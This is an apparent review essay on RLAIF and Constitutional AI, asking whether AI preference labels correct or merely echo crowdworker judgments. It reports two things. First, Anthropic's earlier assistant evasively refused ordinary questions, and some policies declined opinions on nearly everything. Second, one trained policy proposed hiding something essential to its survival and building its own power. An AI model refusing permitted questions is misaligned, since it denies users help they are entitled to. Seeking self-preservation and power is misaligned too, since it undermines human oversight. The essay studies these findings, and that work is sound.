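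In a variant, the labeler reasoned step by step before answering. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, which kept the labeler's choice but removed most of its confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 0.99 to 0.60 reduces the implied gap between the two responses' scores from about 4.6 points to 0.4.

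For this variant, the researchers used a labeler already trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels, because it wrote better explanations. The crowd had therefore helped train the model that judged harm, though not on harm itself.

The researchers combined the AI harmlessness labels with 135,296 human helpfulness labels and trained one reward model on both. About 57% of the labels came from AI. The rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

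### The test on 438 comparisons

Bai and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognize the better of two responses. Anthropic researchers had earlier written 221 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses, and ranked each pair for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By then, models could pick the higher-ranked response well over 90% of the time, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. Most of these concerned subtle forms of harm, and in some the worse response was evasive.

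The researchers used the combined 438 pairs to compare reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels with language models that answered a multiple-choice question. Larger language models did better. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped the larger ones, and averaging over five separate explanations helped a little more. The best language models came close to the human-trained reward models, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match them.

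The answer key for the 438 pairs was the researchers' ranking, so the test measures agreement with Anthropic staff, not with crowdworkers. In an earlier Anthropic project, researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response on only about 63% of pairs. A labeler could therefore do very well on the test and still disagree with crowdworkers on a third of ordinary pairs.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the human-trained reward models. They had learned from labels that rewarded evasive answers, but in some of the new pairs the evasive answer was labeled as worse. A reward model that had correctly learned the crowd's preference would lose points on those pairs.

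In a smaller test that did use crowd ratings, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations. A crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both placed each conversation at an extreme of the harmfulness scale. Reasoning and worked examples again improved accuracy. Because the test included only the clearest cases, it could not show whether the model or the crowd was right when they disagreed.

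Reasoning may make an AI labeler agree more with researchers without making it agree more with crowdworkers. Averaging several explanations slightly improved the match with Anthropic's rankings, but it lowered agreement with ordinary human labels in the study by Lee and colleagues. These results are consistent with careful reasoning leading away from the quick judgments that crowdworkers make, but they are only a hint because the models and tasks were different.

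### Evasive answers

The strongest example in favor of written principles comes from Anthropic's earlier assistant, which the company had trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. When asked for the best career path for a woman, it replied that it was unable to respond. It also declined to say why so many Black and Brown people are in prison, although researchers have studied that question extensively.

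Bai and colleagues attribute this behavior to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful prompts. They wanted an assistant that would refuse to help with unethical requests but always engage with the person and explain its objections. The model trained on AI labels was almost never evasive, and it answered the career question by recommending work that the person cares about and is good at, regardless of which gender usually does it.

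The principles appear to have corrected the crowd's judgment here, though the crowd may have been answering a different question. The earlier instructions covered only which response was more harmless, and a flat refusal is a reasonable answer to that. The researchers note that an assistant that always said "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. They also mention another possible cause. During data collection, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the assistant and had picked the *more harmful* response at each turn. A model can learn what to avoid from such labels, but little about how to answer a hostile question well.

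It is also unclear whether the AI labels made the model less evasive. None of the 16 principles used for labeling mentions evasiveness. The rewritten answers from the first stage were already rarely evasive, and both responses in every pair came from a model trained on them, so the pairs can't have included many flat refusals for the AI labeler to reject. Anthropic changed the labeler, the instructions and the responses all at once, whereas Lee and colleagues later kept the responses fixed and changed only the labels.

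AI labels also produced faults. With too much training, the policy became harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, though they did not measure the effect. Still, changing a sentence and relabeling by machine is much quicker than hiring people to label the data again, which is one of the better arguments for written principles.

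### What the crowd's later preference shows

Crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. They talked with two models at once and chose between their responses at each turn. Anthropic collected 8,135 of these choices for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, across 24 versions of its models.

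Anthropic had changed its instructions to tell crowdworkers that, when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the thoughtful one to the evasive one. The human-trained model had learned from labels collected before this rule existed, but people judged it under the rule. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the crowd had recognized the better judge.

Such a change can have a large effect. Suppose crowdworkers compare the two models 100 times. In 40 cases both responses are harmless but the human-trained model is evasive, and in the other 60 each model wins half the time. Under the new instructions, the AI-trained model wins all 40 of those cases and 30 of the rest, for a win rate of 70%. If crowdworkers had instead favored the evasive response in those 40 cases, as earlier crowdworkers tended to do, the same responses would have given the AI-trained model a win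 rate of 30%.

Bai and colleagues report signs of this effect in their own results. The human-trained model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, and they suspect that it was becoming more evasive and being rated lower for it. Its lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in Anthropic's earlier study. The old labels came mainly from workers on Upwork and MTurk, while the new evaluators came from Surge AI.

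The later preference shows that people will apply the researchers' rule when given it, and that the AI-trained model was better by that rule. It doesn't show that the crowd had reconsidered its earlier labels, since different people were answering a different question. It also counts slightly against the need for an AI labeler. If crowdworkers could reward thoughtful answers in the evaluation, they could presumably have done so in the training data if Anthropic had asked. Anthropic did not include the informative comparison, which would have been with a policy trained on fresh human labels collected under the new instructions.

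The researchers also scored responses to 64 hand-picked prompts using a model trained on crowdworkers' absolute ratings of harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4. This measure did not involve choosing between thoughtful and evasive answers. It showed the AI-trained policies becoming steadily less harmful during training, as did the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The AI labels had therefore taught harmlessness, even if the new instructions accounted for much of their lead over human labels.

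### Models, crowdworkers and careful raters

More recent studies compare models and crowdworkers directly by giving both the same written instructions. Nakamura and colleagues took the instructions from codebooks, which define a category and give rules for deciding whether a text belongs to it. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded texts for 14 political science tasks, as did 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. Each crowdworker worked on one task.

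Each crowdworker labeled 20 texts. The researchers had chosen the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, so difficult texts were overrepresented and agreement was low for everyone. Krippendorff's alpha between the models and the students averaged 0.329 across the 14 tasks, compared with 0.199 between the crowdworkers and the students. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 0.23.

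Results varied a lot around the average. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd did in 11 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On whether newspaper passages concerned the enforcement of smoking bans, alpha was 0.50 for the models and 0.12 for the crowd. The crowd was ahead in three tasks. One was on gun control, where the two groups were effectively tied and both agreed with the students less than chance would predict. On whether Chinese state media was portraying the West as dysfunctional, alpha was 0.43 for the crowd and 0.22 for the models.

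The students were careful, but they had no training in the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. For two of the tasks, the researchers therefore recruited five specialists with doctorates in political science. The table shows how often the specialists' labels matched each group's labels on the same 20 texts per task.

| Compared with the specialists | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
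|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Students | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Crowdworkers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the easier texts, the models matched the specialists about as well as the students did, and much better than the crowd did. On the harder texts, the crowd matched the specialists best, even better than the specialists matched one another. There were only 20 texts of each kind, so the reversal may be due to chance. But the models' clear advantage over the crowd was on texts where the right answer was fairly plain, so a careful reader would seldom need correcting.

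*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage on a task closer to preference labeling, because its labelers judged the quality of chatbot responses. The benchmark measures whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by correcting misinformation or leaving important decisions to the user. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each response at ten points and deducts points according to a written rubric. When a student wants help thinking through a problem, a response loses seven points for giving away the solution and four for asking no guiding questions.

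The researchers had 468 paid online participants judge 900 of the responses, with about five people judging each. They gave participants materials as similar to o3's as possible and asked them to explain the problems they found. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between each person and the average of the others. The comparison is nearly fair because both o3 and each person are compared with an average of several people.

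The result is good evidence that o3 predicts the group's average judgment better than one of its members does, but weaker evidence that o3 has better judgment. As in the simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model may have done better only because its scores contained less noise. When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where o3 and the participants disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggest that the participants lacked knowledge or spent too little time. But they had written the rubric, and would naturally side with whichever labeler followed it more closely. They do not treat the crowd's scores as the truth, and they call for tests with expert judges, such as teachers for the questions about learning.

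*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found contrary evidence in real preference labels. It used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If AI labelers judge more like careful people, they should side with the experts, but all three open-weight models that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd. The largest gap was 53.8% agreement with the crowd to 46.9% with the experts, counting ties as a third possible answer. The other two gaps were 5.2 and 3.7 points.

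Those figures cover only pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders. Over all pairs, the gaps shrink to between two and four points, and two of them are no longer clearly different from zero. The two experts who labeled each pair also disagreed half the time, so their labels are not an especially reliable standard. Jha first thought that noise in the labels explained the models' lean towards the crowd, but dropped this explanation because the more consistent models leaned less. The experiment did not test what a constitution would add, but it does show that a model that agrees closely with careful raters on codebooks and rubrics need not do so when judging which response is better.

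### Better reading or better values

A model that matches trained or careful coders may have shown only that it reads instructions well. Deciding whether a loan condition concerns fiscal policy takes attention and some knowledge but hardly any moral judgment, whereas judging whether an answer is harmful, or whether a blunt answer is better than a gentle one, often depends on what the labeler cares about. A model could excel at classifying loan conditions without being especially reliable on harm or tone.

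Some of the crowd's disadvantage comes from the instructions. In one task, labelers judged whether Cold War advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for this task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 or more with the students. Alpha among the crowdworkers rose from 0.05 to 0.36, and their agreement with the students rose from 60% to 66%, an increase too small to rule out chance. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer codebook, as one would expect if the task mainly required following detailed instructions.

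Agreement rates can't distinguish a careless rater from one who disagrees with the instructions. Sturgeon and colleagues' rubric deducts points when an assistant agrees to be the user's companion or partner, though they acknowledge that some people see nothing wrong with this. A participant who scores by that view will lower the human agreement rate just as much as one who skimmed the response.

In Constitutional AI, the values are supposed to come from the people who write the principles, so the labeler doesn't need better values than the crowd. It needs to apply the chosen values accurately and consistently, which depends mainly on reading well. A crowdworker's label reflects the instructions but also the worker's own opinions, misunderstandings and fatigue, and nobody can separate these influences afterwards. If a developer has decided that explaining a refusal is better than stonewalling,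 a labeler that follows that decision on 180,000 pairs is better than one that follows it on only some of them.

I find this argument convincing, but it supports only a narrower claim, that the AI labels are better by the standard of whoever wrote the principles. Where they disagree with the crowd's labels, the disagreement is a correction only for someone who accepts that standard.

In Anthropic's case, the standard was largely the company's own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers who choose fairly specific principles build some of their own preferences into them.

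Asking the public to approve the principles would help only if the answers reflect considered views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that most people will agree with an abstract principle such as "respect autonomy" without having thought about it, and that support may depend on wording. Support for "AI should be honest" could differ from support for "AI should not deceive users".

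The reply also works best for principles specific enough to settle a case, and many of Anthropic's were not. If the instruction is to choose what a wise and friendly person would say, the labeler has to decide what such a person is like. A crowdworker would have to rely on their own idea of wisdom, just as an AI labeler has to rely on the one it learned in training. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different models can interpret the same principles differently.

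## The case that AI labels reproduce values already present in human text

When a principle is too vague to settle a case, an AI labeler has to rely on what it learned in training, most of which came from people. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing. Later stages often add answers and ratings that people gave. Skeptics conclude that an AI labeler that agrees with crowdworkers is closer to repeating human judgments it has already learned than to confirming them independently.

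Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses the same problem with human experts, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but anyone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a follower. Even if a follower adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, the follower's agreement adds no evidence if he is just as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one. Agreement adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

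Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who had good reasons for choosing one guru over others, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. An AI labeler's judgments might likewise carry some weight if its developer chose good training text. But that wouldn't show whether the labeler can catch a mistake that most people make about a particular pair of responses.

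### The latent value hypothesis

Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a mathematical account of how an AI labeler could draw its judgments from human text. The account starts from the puzzle that a model can become safer by training on its own judgments, although no new information enters the system. If the model could already recognize a response as harmful, it is unclear why it wrote that response, and if it couldn't, it is unclear how its judgment would help.

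Young's latent value hypothesis is that a model learns more about human values in pretraining than it uses when it writes, and that a constitution brings this knowledge out.

A language model represents a prompt and response internally as a vector h, a long list of numbers. Young assumes that one direction in the space of these vectors, v*, corresponds to true value, which in most of the paper means safety. The value of a response depends on how far h extends in that direction:

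true value = ⟨h, v*⟩ + noise.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The noise is whatever affects the value of the response but is missing from h.

A second direction, w, describes ordinary writing. The higher ⟨h, w⟩ is, the more likely the model is to produce the response. Most text has little to do with values, so Young expects w to point only slightly towards v*.

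A constitution selects a third direction, v_c, for judging. The labeler scores each response by ⟨h, v_c⟩ and turns the difference between two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on the resulting labels then moves the writing direction from w to

w + λv_c.

The number λ is larger when the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point is weaker. For a small λ, the average true value of the responses changes by about

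λ⟨Σ_w v_c, v*⟩.

Here Σ_w is the covariance matrix of h, which records how much each feature of the original model's responses varies and which features vary together. To first order, training helps only if ⟨Σ_w v_c, v*⟩ is positive. If all features vary equally and independently, this means v_c has to point more towards v* than away from it.

Young works through an example with two dimensions. True value is v* = (1, 0), so only the first number matters. Ordinary writing is w = (0.1, 0.995), which is almost unrelated to value. The constitution selects v_c = (0.95, 0.31), which is close to v*. With λ = 1, training gives

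w + v_c = (1.05, 1.305),

or about (0.63, 0.78) after rescaling to length one. The share of the writing direction that points towards true value has risen from 0.1 to 0.63, though the model has learned no new facts about harm. A bad constitution that selects (−0.8, 0.6) would instead move the direction to about (−0.40, 0.92), and the model would start to favor unsafe responses.

The covariance matrix can reverse the result. Suppose the second number measures how confident a response sounds, and the model's more confident responses tend to be less safe. If safety has a variance of 1, confidence has a variance of 16, and their covariance is −3.5, the same seemingly good constitution gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.31 × (−3.5), or about −0.14. The constitution gives confidence only a small weight, but confidence varies so much more than safety that training on the labels makes the model less safe.

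Young argues that harmful constitutions exist because pretraining text includes antisocial writing as well as ethics. Young adds that such constitutions need not look malicious. A principle about being authentic or "not being preachy" might select a harmful direction without anyone noticing. Anthropic's original constitution included a few principles of this kind.

### The ceiling on AI labels

Even a perfect constitution can only bring out what the model has encoded. Young measures how much of a response's true value is encoded in h using ρ, the correlation between the true value and the part h captures, which ranges from 0 to 1. A labeler that could see true value would gain about 0.56 standard deviations by picking the better of two responses instead of a random one. A labeler that relies on h gains at most ρ times as much.

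With ρ = 0.8, it therefore gets 80% of the possible gain. Under the same assumptions of normally distributed values and noise, it picks the better response on about 80% of pairs, compared with about 70% when ρ = 0.6. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't raise this limit, because every label lacks the same information.

Young concludes that a larger labeler may help more than a larger set of labels, citing the advantage of larger labelers in Lee and colleagues' study. However, the cited figures measure agreement with human labels, not the quality of the trained policies. Young also expects AI labels to fail on new ethical dilemmas, culture-specific norms and values that changed after pretraining, and suggests adding human labels for these. That is plausible, but Lee and colleagues found no detectable benefit the one time they tried combining the two kinds of label.

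### What the hypothesis leaves unproved

The most important assumption in Young's argument is that a constitution written to elicit judgments about values selects a direction, v_c, close to v*. Young doesn't explain how the constitution's wording does this. If v_c is close to v*, it follows easily that training helps. But a skeptic doubts that it is close, and would expect v_c to point towards whatever people writing on the internet most often treat as good. Young accepts that "alignment" here means alignment with the values encoded in pretraining, which may not be the right ones.

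Young also acknowledges that there may be no single v*, since people and cultures disagree about harm. In an appendix, Young allows several value directions and shows that a constitution may improve some while damaging others. The directions that improve both helpfulness and harmlessness span 120 degrees if those two values are 60 degrees apart, but only 60 degrees if they are 120 degrees apart. Some values, such as formality, don't fit a direction at all. A response can be too formal or not formal enough, so pushing every response the same way helps some and harms others.

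The linear assumption follows a popular idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to a 2022 paper. Young's main evidence that this holds for values is a 2024 finding that a single direction controls refusal in 13 chat models and can be found even before safety training. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that whole regions of up to five dimensions control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Refusal is also an imperfect proxy for values, since models refuse some requests for being unclear or beyond their abilities.

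Young ran no new experiments, but other researchers have looked for moral concepts in models that have had only pretraining. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short scenarios to derive a direction for each concern. In all 35 combinations of model and concern, Reddit posts that people had labeled with the concern tended to lie further along its direction than other posts did, though in the weakest cases the separation was only a little better than chance. Later training strengthened some directions and weakened others but did not create them.

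Moral distinctions also appear early in pretraining. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a simple classifier could detect the moral difference between words such as "betrayed" and "greeted" from a small model's internal state after 1,000 steps. Distinctions that depended on several words together took about 5,000 steps.

These results support the first half of Young's hypothesis, that pretraining encodes moral concepts, but they count against a single value direction. They also don't show good judgment, because a model can recognize that a post is about loyalty and still give loyalty the wrong weight in a given case.

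### Reward models keep some of their base model's values

The clearest evidence that a base model (the language model a developer starts from) shapes preference judgments comes from reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the choice of base model considerably affects a reward model's values, so preference labels alone don't determine them.

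Researchers took ten highly ranked reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, and gave them 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The researchers compared the scores that each model gave to words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency, or individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and the other covers communion, or relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

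For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring words in both groups, but by less in the Llama-based models, which averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, than in the Gemma-based models, which averaged five and zero.

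The ten models came from several developers, so the labels used to train them could have produced the difference. Two further tests make this unlikely as the main explanation. In the first, the researchers measured the probability that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model assigned to each word as an answer. The same difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

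Second, they trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical labels and settings. The gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 labeled pairs, the gap was smaller when there were more pairs, but mitigating it took about 100,000, slightly more than the 92,000 in the summary dataset that Lee and colleagues used. The researchers also tested a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, and its gap from the other two did not close even with 100,000 pairs.

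Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values, so ordinary training might not leave such a gap.

The study covers one-word answers and a few dimensions of value, and its own training runs used small models. It also tested reward models, not AI labelers that follow a prompt. The result should still worry anyone who relies on AI labels, because training on human labels often only partly shifted these reward models away from their base models' preferences. A labeler that uses a pretrained model directly has only its prompt to shift those preferences.

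Llama and Gemma ranked the words differently, which would be surprising if AI labelers simply reproduced a common human judgment. Each model seems to have learned its own version of human values, which depends on the text and training its developer chose.

### From training text to values

Christian and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining but not to particular texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text directly by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened the effects but did not remove them. Because the added documents were synthetic and about AI itself, the experiment shows that pretraining text can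 change how a model behaves but does not show that ordinary web text produces its judgments about tone or harm.

For ordinary text, the evidence is correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political positions in several training datasets with those of the models trained on them. Across eight policy issues, the correlation averaged 0.88, and it was already strong in most models before post-training. But the datasets were politically very similar to each other (average correlation 0.96), so a model's views would have matched another model's training data almost as well as its own.

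After pretraining, an AI labeler can also absorb human judgments, or those of an earlier model, from the example answers it learns to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the training that comes after pretraining and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established their values. Later training on preference labels seldom changed those values much.

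### Why agreement cannot reveal independence

If an AI labeler has inherited some of the crowd's mistakes, the agreement rate will not expose it. Let e_h be the share of pairs on which the human label is wrong, e_a the share on which the AI label is wrong, and c the share on which both are wrong. On a two-way choice, the labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The human label alone is wrong on e_h − c of the pairs, and the AI label alone on e_a − c. Subtracting both from one gives

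agreement = 1 − e_h − e_a + 2c.

Suppose human labels are wrong on 15% of pairs and AI labels agree with them on 78%, as PaLM 2's did on summaries. If the errors are independent, c, the share of pairs that both get wrong, is 0.15 × e_a, where e_a is the AI error rate. The formula then gives an e_a of 10%, so the AI labeler is right on 90% of pairs, compared with 85% for the human labelers. If both are wrong on the same 10% of pairs, e_a is 27%, and the AI labeler is right on only 73%. At a fixed agreement rate, each extra percentage point of shared errors lowers the implied AI accuracy by two points.

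The table shows how much depends on c when human error and agreement stay fixed at 15% and 78%.

| Pairs on which both are wrong | AI accuracy | Shared choice is right when they agree | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (independent errors) | 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 5% | 83% | 94% | 45% |
| 10% | 73% | 87% | 23% |
| 11.7% | 70% | 85% | 15% |
| 15% | 63% | 81% | 0% |

If the AI labeler's errors are independent of the human's, its agreement raises the chance that a human label is right from 85% to 98%. With 10% shared errors, agreement raises that chance only to 87%. At 11.7%, agreement adds nothing, because the AI labeler agrees equally often with right and wrong human labels, as Goldman's follower does. Above 11.7%, agreement lowers the chance that the human label is right.

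The last column is relevant to the argument that an AI labeler corrects the crowd. A developer who follows the AI label whenever it disagrees with the crowd's gains accuracy if the errors are independent but loses accuracy with 5% or more shared errors, even though the agreement rate would be 78% in both cases.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of correcting for the older test's errors, but both require its error rates.

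We can estimate people's error rate on preference labels from how often two of them agree only if their mistakes are independent. Two people who agree on 74.5% of pairs are each wrong on 15% if their errors are independent, but on nearly 23% if they are both wrong on 10% of pairs. People share many tendencies that could lead them to make the same mistakes, such as preferring long or confident answers. Hiring more people with the same tendencies would measure their agreement more precisely without improving the estimate of their error.

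Comparing more AI labelers doesn't solve the problem either. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) shows that, without known answers, the same AI judgments are compatible with both independent and correlated errors. Measuring c requires pairs with trusted answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used such a set to measure shared errors among AI judges. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

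n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

These correlations are between models, and the correlation between a model and a crowdworker could be lower. But they show that the example above is plausible, because the case with 10% shared errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38, which is between the two figures that Hossain and colleagues measured. Even at the lower figure, 0.21, the AI accuracy implied by 78% agreement falls from 90% to about 82%.

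### Norms that the crowd also learned

The best reply to the skeptics is that human text contains much more than the opinions of crowdworkers. Pretraining data includes moral philosophy, court judgments, medical guidelines and arguments about what people owe each other. A model that draws on this material could assess some responses better than a person who has a minute to spend on each pair, even though everything it knows about values came from people. Similarly, a judge who learned the law from books relies on human sources, but the judge's rulings are not copies of public opinion.

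Goldman's own test allows for this because it doesn't require full independence. The second opinion only has to be more likely to agree with a true judgment than with a false one. That can happen if the second person reached the view separately, or heard the first person's reasons and checked them for mistakes. An AI labeler that applies what it learned from a medical guideline could detect a dangerous answer that a crowdworker had preferred for its friendly tone.

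An AI labeler can therefore agree with human raters for two reasons. It may reproduce their labels because it has learned which responses they tend to choose, including the choices they make in haste or because an answer looks impressive. Or the labeler and the raters may have learned the same norm from the same culture, such as that one shouldn't help a stranger get into a neighbor's wifi. In the second case neither has copied the other, and each can be used to catch the other's mistakes in applying the norm.

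When human and AI labelers share a norm, their agreement is useful evidence that they applied it well, but not that the norm is right. Suppose human labels are wrong on 15% of pairs, with 10 points from carelessness and 5 from a mistaken norm that the AI labeler also holds. If the two are careless independently and agree on 78% of pairs, the AI labeler is right on about 80% of all pairs, and when the two agree, they are right about 92% of the time. Adding more labelers who hold the same norm would catch more of the careless mistakes but none of the other 5 points, because on those pairs even a careful labeler gives the wrong answer.

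Some evidence suggests that AI labelers can agree with human labelers without being trained on human preference labels. The PaLM 2 models in Lee and colleagues' study had not been through RLHF, and most of the labelers in Constitutional AI were plain pretrained models. Many newer labelers were trained on preference labels, so direct imitation is harder to rule out for them. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 tracked the average human rating better than those of 29 of 36 people did, and suggests that training on aggregate human preferences may be the reason.

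It is less clear whether AI labelers make much use of the expert writing they were trained on. Yu and colleagues cite research in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to, or better than, that of professional ethicists. But those ratings measure what people find persuasive, which is close to what crowdworkers' labels already measure. Jha found that models agreed slightly more with crowdworkers than with experts, which is weak evidence that the models do not make much use of expert writing.

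Pretraining also does not treat expert writing as more authoritative. A model learns to predict a careful legal argument and a careless forum post by the same method, and there are many more forum posts. A constitution could in principle direct the labeler towards expert writing by asking what a doctor or a judge would prefer. If it does, changing the constitution should change the labels, especially on pairs where expert and popular opinion differ.

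## Whether the written principles change the labels

The principles in a constitution contribute to an AI labeler's agreement with crowdworkers only if different principles would have produced different labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) writes the labeler's score as S(P, Q, X), where P is the written principle, Q is the prompt, and X is the response. To test whether the principles matter, one can keep the prompt and responses fixed, change P, and count how many labels change.

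If the written principles change hardly any labels, the labeler is relying on judgments it learned in training, and its agreement with people is little evidence about the principles. That would weaken the claim that written principles improve on crowd judgment. If they change many labels, agreement with people depends on who wrote the principles, which would weaken the case for treating that agreement as independent support for the crowd's judgment.

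Lee and colleagues gave their labeler a page of guidance, which raised its agreement with human labels on summaries by only about two points. This suggests that written principles change the labels little, but the test was weak because the guidance described much the same standard the labeler was already applying. A stronger test would use principles that differ from one another or from that standard.

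### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether an instruction to do what is best for humanity could replace a long list of rules. Their largest models, at 175 billion parameters, are now dated, but one of their comparisons changed only the principles.

The researchers wanted to discourage five traits in how a chatbot talks about itself: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They generated questions to draw out each trait and had a small model write two responses to each question. A pretrained labeler then chose between the responses. In one version, its prompt contained a principle aimed at that trait, and in the other, one of nine wordings of the general principle, such as a request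 for the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race". The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

On questions about these traits, the specific principles produced a slightly better reward model than the general principle did, although the two models were almost equal on some traits. The general principle's model did worst on claims to an identity, where it scored the safe answer higher nearly 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only tenuously connected to the good of humanity.

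The general principle did better on ordinary harm, in a test of 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had independently agreed which response was less harmful. Both reward models had learned from the same prompts and responses, so the difference must have come from the principles. Another reward model, trained with the general principle on a wider set of 97,706 questions, predicted the crowdworkers' choices better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

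None of the nine wordings mentions insults, crime or dangerous advice. The labeler had to connect these topics with the good of humanity on its own, which supports the view that it had already learned what people consider harmful. However, pairs on which four people agree are clear cases, and a labeler may need more guidance on less clear ones.

Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies from the same partly trained helpful model:

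- one on general-principle labels alone
- one on those labels and an equal number of human helpfulness labels
- one on human helpfulness labels and AI harmlessness labels made with the 16 principles of Constitutional AI.

Crowdworkers compared the models in live conversations, under the same rule against evasiveness as in Constitutional AI. They found the second policy about as helpful as the third and nearly as harmless. The first became steadily less helpful and eventually evasive, which also lowered its harmlessness rating. On a separate measure of harmfulness that didn't penalize evasiveness, the first policy was the least harmful of the three.

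The policies differed more in how they talked about themselves. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the policy trained with the 16 principles suggested hiding it and building its own power. The policy trained with the general principle and human helpfulness labels said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive. Both general-principle policies also declined to give opinions on almost any subject, including immigration. The principles may not explain all of these differences, because the general-principle labels came from questions about AI traits and the other harmlessness labels came from attempts to provoke harmful answers.

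The general principle therefore produced a reasonably harmless assistant, but it gave developers less control over particular traits. It also relied on the model's idea of what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, since that idea will be tied to a particular culture and presumably depends on the model's pretraining data.

### The same conversations under 185 principles

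In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared a much larger set of 185 principles, taken from Anthropic's constitution, public suggestions, psychological theories of value and other sources. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, applied each principle separately to the same 1,800 conversations, each with two responses and a human choice between them.

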